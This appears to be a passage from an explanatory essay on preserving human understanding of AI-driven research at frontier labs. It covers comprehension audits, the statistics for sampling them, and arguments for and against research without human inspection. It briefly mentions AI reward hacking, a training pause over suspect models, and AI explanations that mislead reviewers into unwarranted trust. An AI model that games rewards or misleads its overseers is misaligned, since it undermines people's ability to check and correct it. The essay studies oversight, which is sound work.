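This is a position paper with no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from essay writing, chatbots and older kinds of automation. Nobody seems to have followed researchers at a frontier lab for a year to see whether they get worse at finding errors. Mitchell and colleagues infer from known parts that the loop is possible, but they have not observed it. A lab could look for it by checking whether new models' summaries become shorter and more confident while reviewers catch fewer planted errors.

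### How much understanding is enough

Nobody can understand everything that thousands of agents do, so the useful standard is a minimum. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose one that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least understanding that a person in a given role needs for their oversight to work, and it consists of three abilities. Bodkin's invented ranking program, which gave a median safety score to a model version that had never taken the safety test, can illustrate them:

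| Ability | What the person must be able to do | In the ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find errors in output that looks plausible | Notice that the top version has a safety score but no safety test |
| Reconstruction | Work out how a result came about, under time pressure and without an AI summary | Trace the score to the rule that fills gaps with the median |
| Boundary awareness | Recognise when the work must stop or go to someone else | Refuse to rank a version with a missing safety result |

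Being good at one of these doesn't make up for lacking another. An engineer who notices the strange score but can't trace it may have to ask the agent that wrote the program. However, the standard doesn't require people to do the work by hand. A developer can forget the exact commands of a programming language and still reason about how a program might fail.

Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. AI help hides the loss of understanding during normal operation, so the loss becomes visible only when something unusual happens. This explains why a failure would look sudden, but understanding might still decline gradually, and they have no measurements that locate a threshold. Their proposal is probably most useful for writing job requirements, because a lab would have to state what each reviewer must be able to explain without AI.

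In their view, responsibility has to match a person's ability to check the work and intervene. If a lab has an engineer approve 200 changes a day, it shouldn't hold the engineer responsible for a defect in one of them, because the engineer's main function would then be to take the blame. The lab can instead change the tools, add a second reviewer, or hold the manager who set the workload responsible.

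### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with consequences, the comprehension audit, which examines people rather than the code or the model. An audit covers a contribution, meaning a piece of research that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset or an experiment with its conclusion. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

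The auditors, preferably outsiders working inside the lab, select some contributions at random and others because they are important or show signs of hasty review. They read the code, plans and results and prepare questions before the team knows about the audit. They may use AI to navigate the material, but they must understand it well enough to lead the discussion themselves.

The team then gets short notice, so nobody has time to learn the work just for the audit. If the meeting doesn't happen within the set period, the contribution goes on hold until it does.

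The *oral examination* lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. Team members explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what surprised them. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must also disclose anything they learned only after approving the work. No single person has to know everything, but at least one person must have a good answer for each important aspect. This is collective understanding, as in the executive's case. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't.

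The auditors grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts, or knowledge lost when a colleague left. One critical gap means a failure. A team does not fail for a poor scientific judgement it can explain, because the audit tests understanding rather than talent.

After a failure, the lab must halt the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team understands it. The team can appeal, but the halt stays in force in the meantime. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses permission to release anything and must withdraw affected systems. The consequences fall on the organisation, and managers may not punish individuals, because people who fear for their jobs would have more reason to bluff.

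The halt would keep the ranking program's winner out of use until the team understood how the program handles incomplete runs.

### How many audits a lab needs

Random audits follow the same formula as random spot checks of code. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Solving for n gives the number of audits a lab needs:

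n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 99% chance of detection when a quarter of contributions would fail, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75) = 16.01. Since 16 audits fall just short, the lab needs 17.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
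| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors always recognise a failure. If they recognise only 80% of failures, the lab needs 21 audits instead of 17. If several audited contributions come from the same team, they may pass or fail together, so the lab learns less from each audit.

Even if all 17 audits end in a pass, the lab can be 95% confident only that fewer than 16% of contributions would fail. A single failure, on the other hand, doesn't show that a quarter of the work is poorly understood, because 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure even when the failure rate is 5%. It would make sense to respond to one failure with more audits, in addition to the halt.

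The threat of a halt is meant to give labs an incentive to improve their understanding, but it also puts auditors under great pressure to be lenient. If each audit has a 10% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 17 audits is 83%. If most contributions feed into the next model, a lab that ran 17 audits a quarter would face a halt to its main release in most quarters until understanding improved.

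Nobody has run such an audit at a frontier lab, even as a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, and lab staff about 150 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate used earlier for a researcher, that is roughly $170,000, far less than the computing for OpenAI's investigation probably cost. The figure excludes the time researchers would spend keeping up with their agents' work to pass the audits, which would probably be the largest cost.

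The pilot would test whether auditors agree with each other and can prepare in time. It wouldn't impose any halts. If the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

### The case for research without human inspection

Some groups want AI research to proceed without humans understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a research agenda by Lu and others that aims to automate AI research fully, without human inspection, and a startup, Recursive, that uses automated reviewers to detect reward hacking. In an open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, agents already run small training experiments in a loop without anyone reviewing the intermediate results.

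There are good arguments for this. People have always understood complex software only partly, and they forget what they learn. An engineer may remember little about a program from last year, whereas a model can read all of it and answer questions at any hour. Agents also leave more records than people do. And AI review may be better than human review. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, an automated check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

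Understanding the work also takes a lot of staff time. If 1,000 researchers each spent a fifth of their time studying what their agents had done, that would equal the work of 200 full-time staff, who might prevent more harm by building tests, monitors and secure environments. Labs also already depend on neural networks that nobody understands, and the comprehension audit exempts these. Someone who relies on tests for the model itself could reasonably ask why the code around it needs a higher standard.

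The result with the paid testers supports this side less than it seems to. The testers had little reason to know what the commands would do, so their poor performance is evidence against approval without understanding, which both sides can agree is a weak check. It is little evidence of how an engineer who knows the system would perform.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that AI explanations can be wrong and can increase trust without good reason, and that judging them requires the skills that AI use erodes. Lin and colleagues add that people who can follow an explanation may not be able to work it out themselves when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Explanations can still help, since the participants who asked for them learned well in both Shen and Tamkin's experiment and Contractor and Reyes's. But those participants used the explanations to build their own understanding and demonstrated it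 on a test without AI, whereas a reviewer who only reads an explanation and clicks "approve" hasn't demonstrated any understanding.

As models improve, people will have fewer errors to catch, which seems to favour research without inspection. Lin and colleagues respond that people then get less practice and are worse prepared for the rare failure. That is true, but the lab may still be safer overall if failures become rare enough and automated checks catch most of those that remain. That depends on how bad the uncaught failures are, and for a frontier lab they could be very bad.

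Bodkin and colleagues want human oversight to remain mandatory until there is a strong safety case for AI review. They note that Lu's group and Recursive both acknowledge that safety is an open problem. Those who want to remove people from oversight can answer that nobody has proved human understanding to be adequate either. No study has shown that teams who can explain their work release fewer dangerous systems.

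The best reason to keep some understanding of the work is that a lab may suddenly have to stop trusting its models. When OpenAI paused training in July, its teams had to decide one workload at a time what could safely resume. If nobody but the suspect models had been able to explain those workloads, the teams would have had to accept the models' explanations or leave everything paused. Another company's model could help only if the lab were willing to show it the code.

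This reason requires only that each critical system have a few people who could explain it and keep it running, or shut it down, without AI. If a lab had 50 such systems and three people spent a fifth of their time on each, that would take the equivalent of 30 full-time staff instead of 200. Those people should learn at least some of what they know from the code and their own experiments. If all their knowledge comes from the model's explanations, they will probably have learned its mistakes too.
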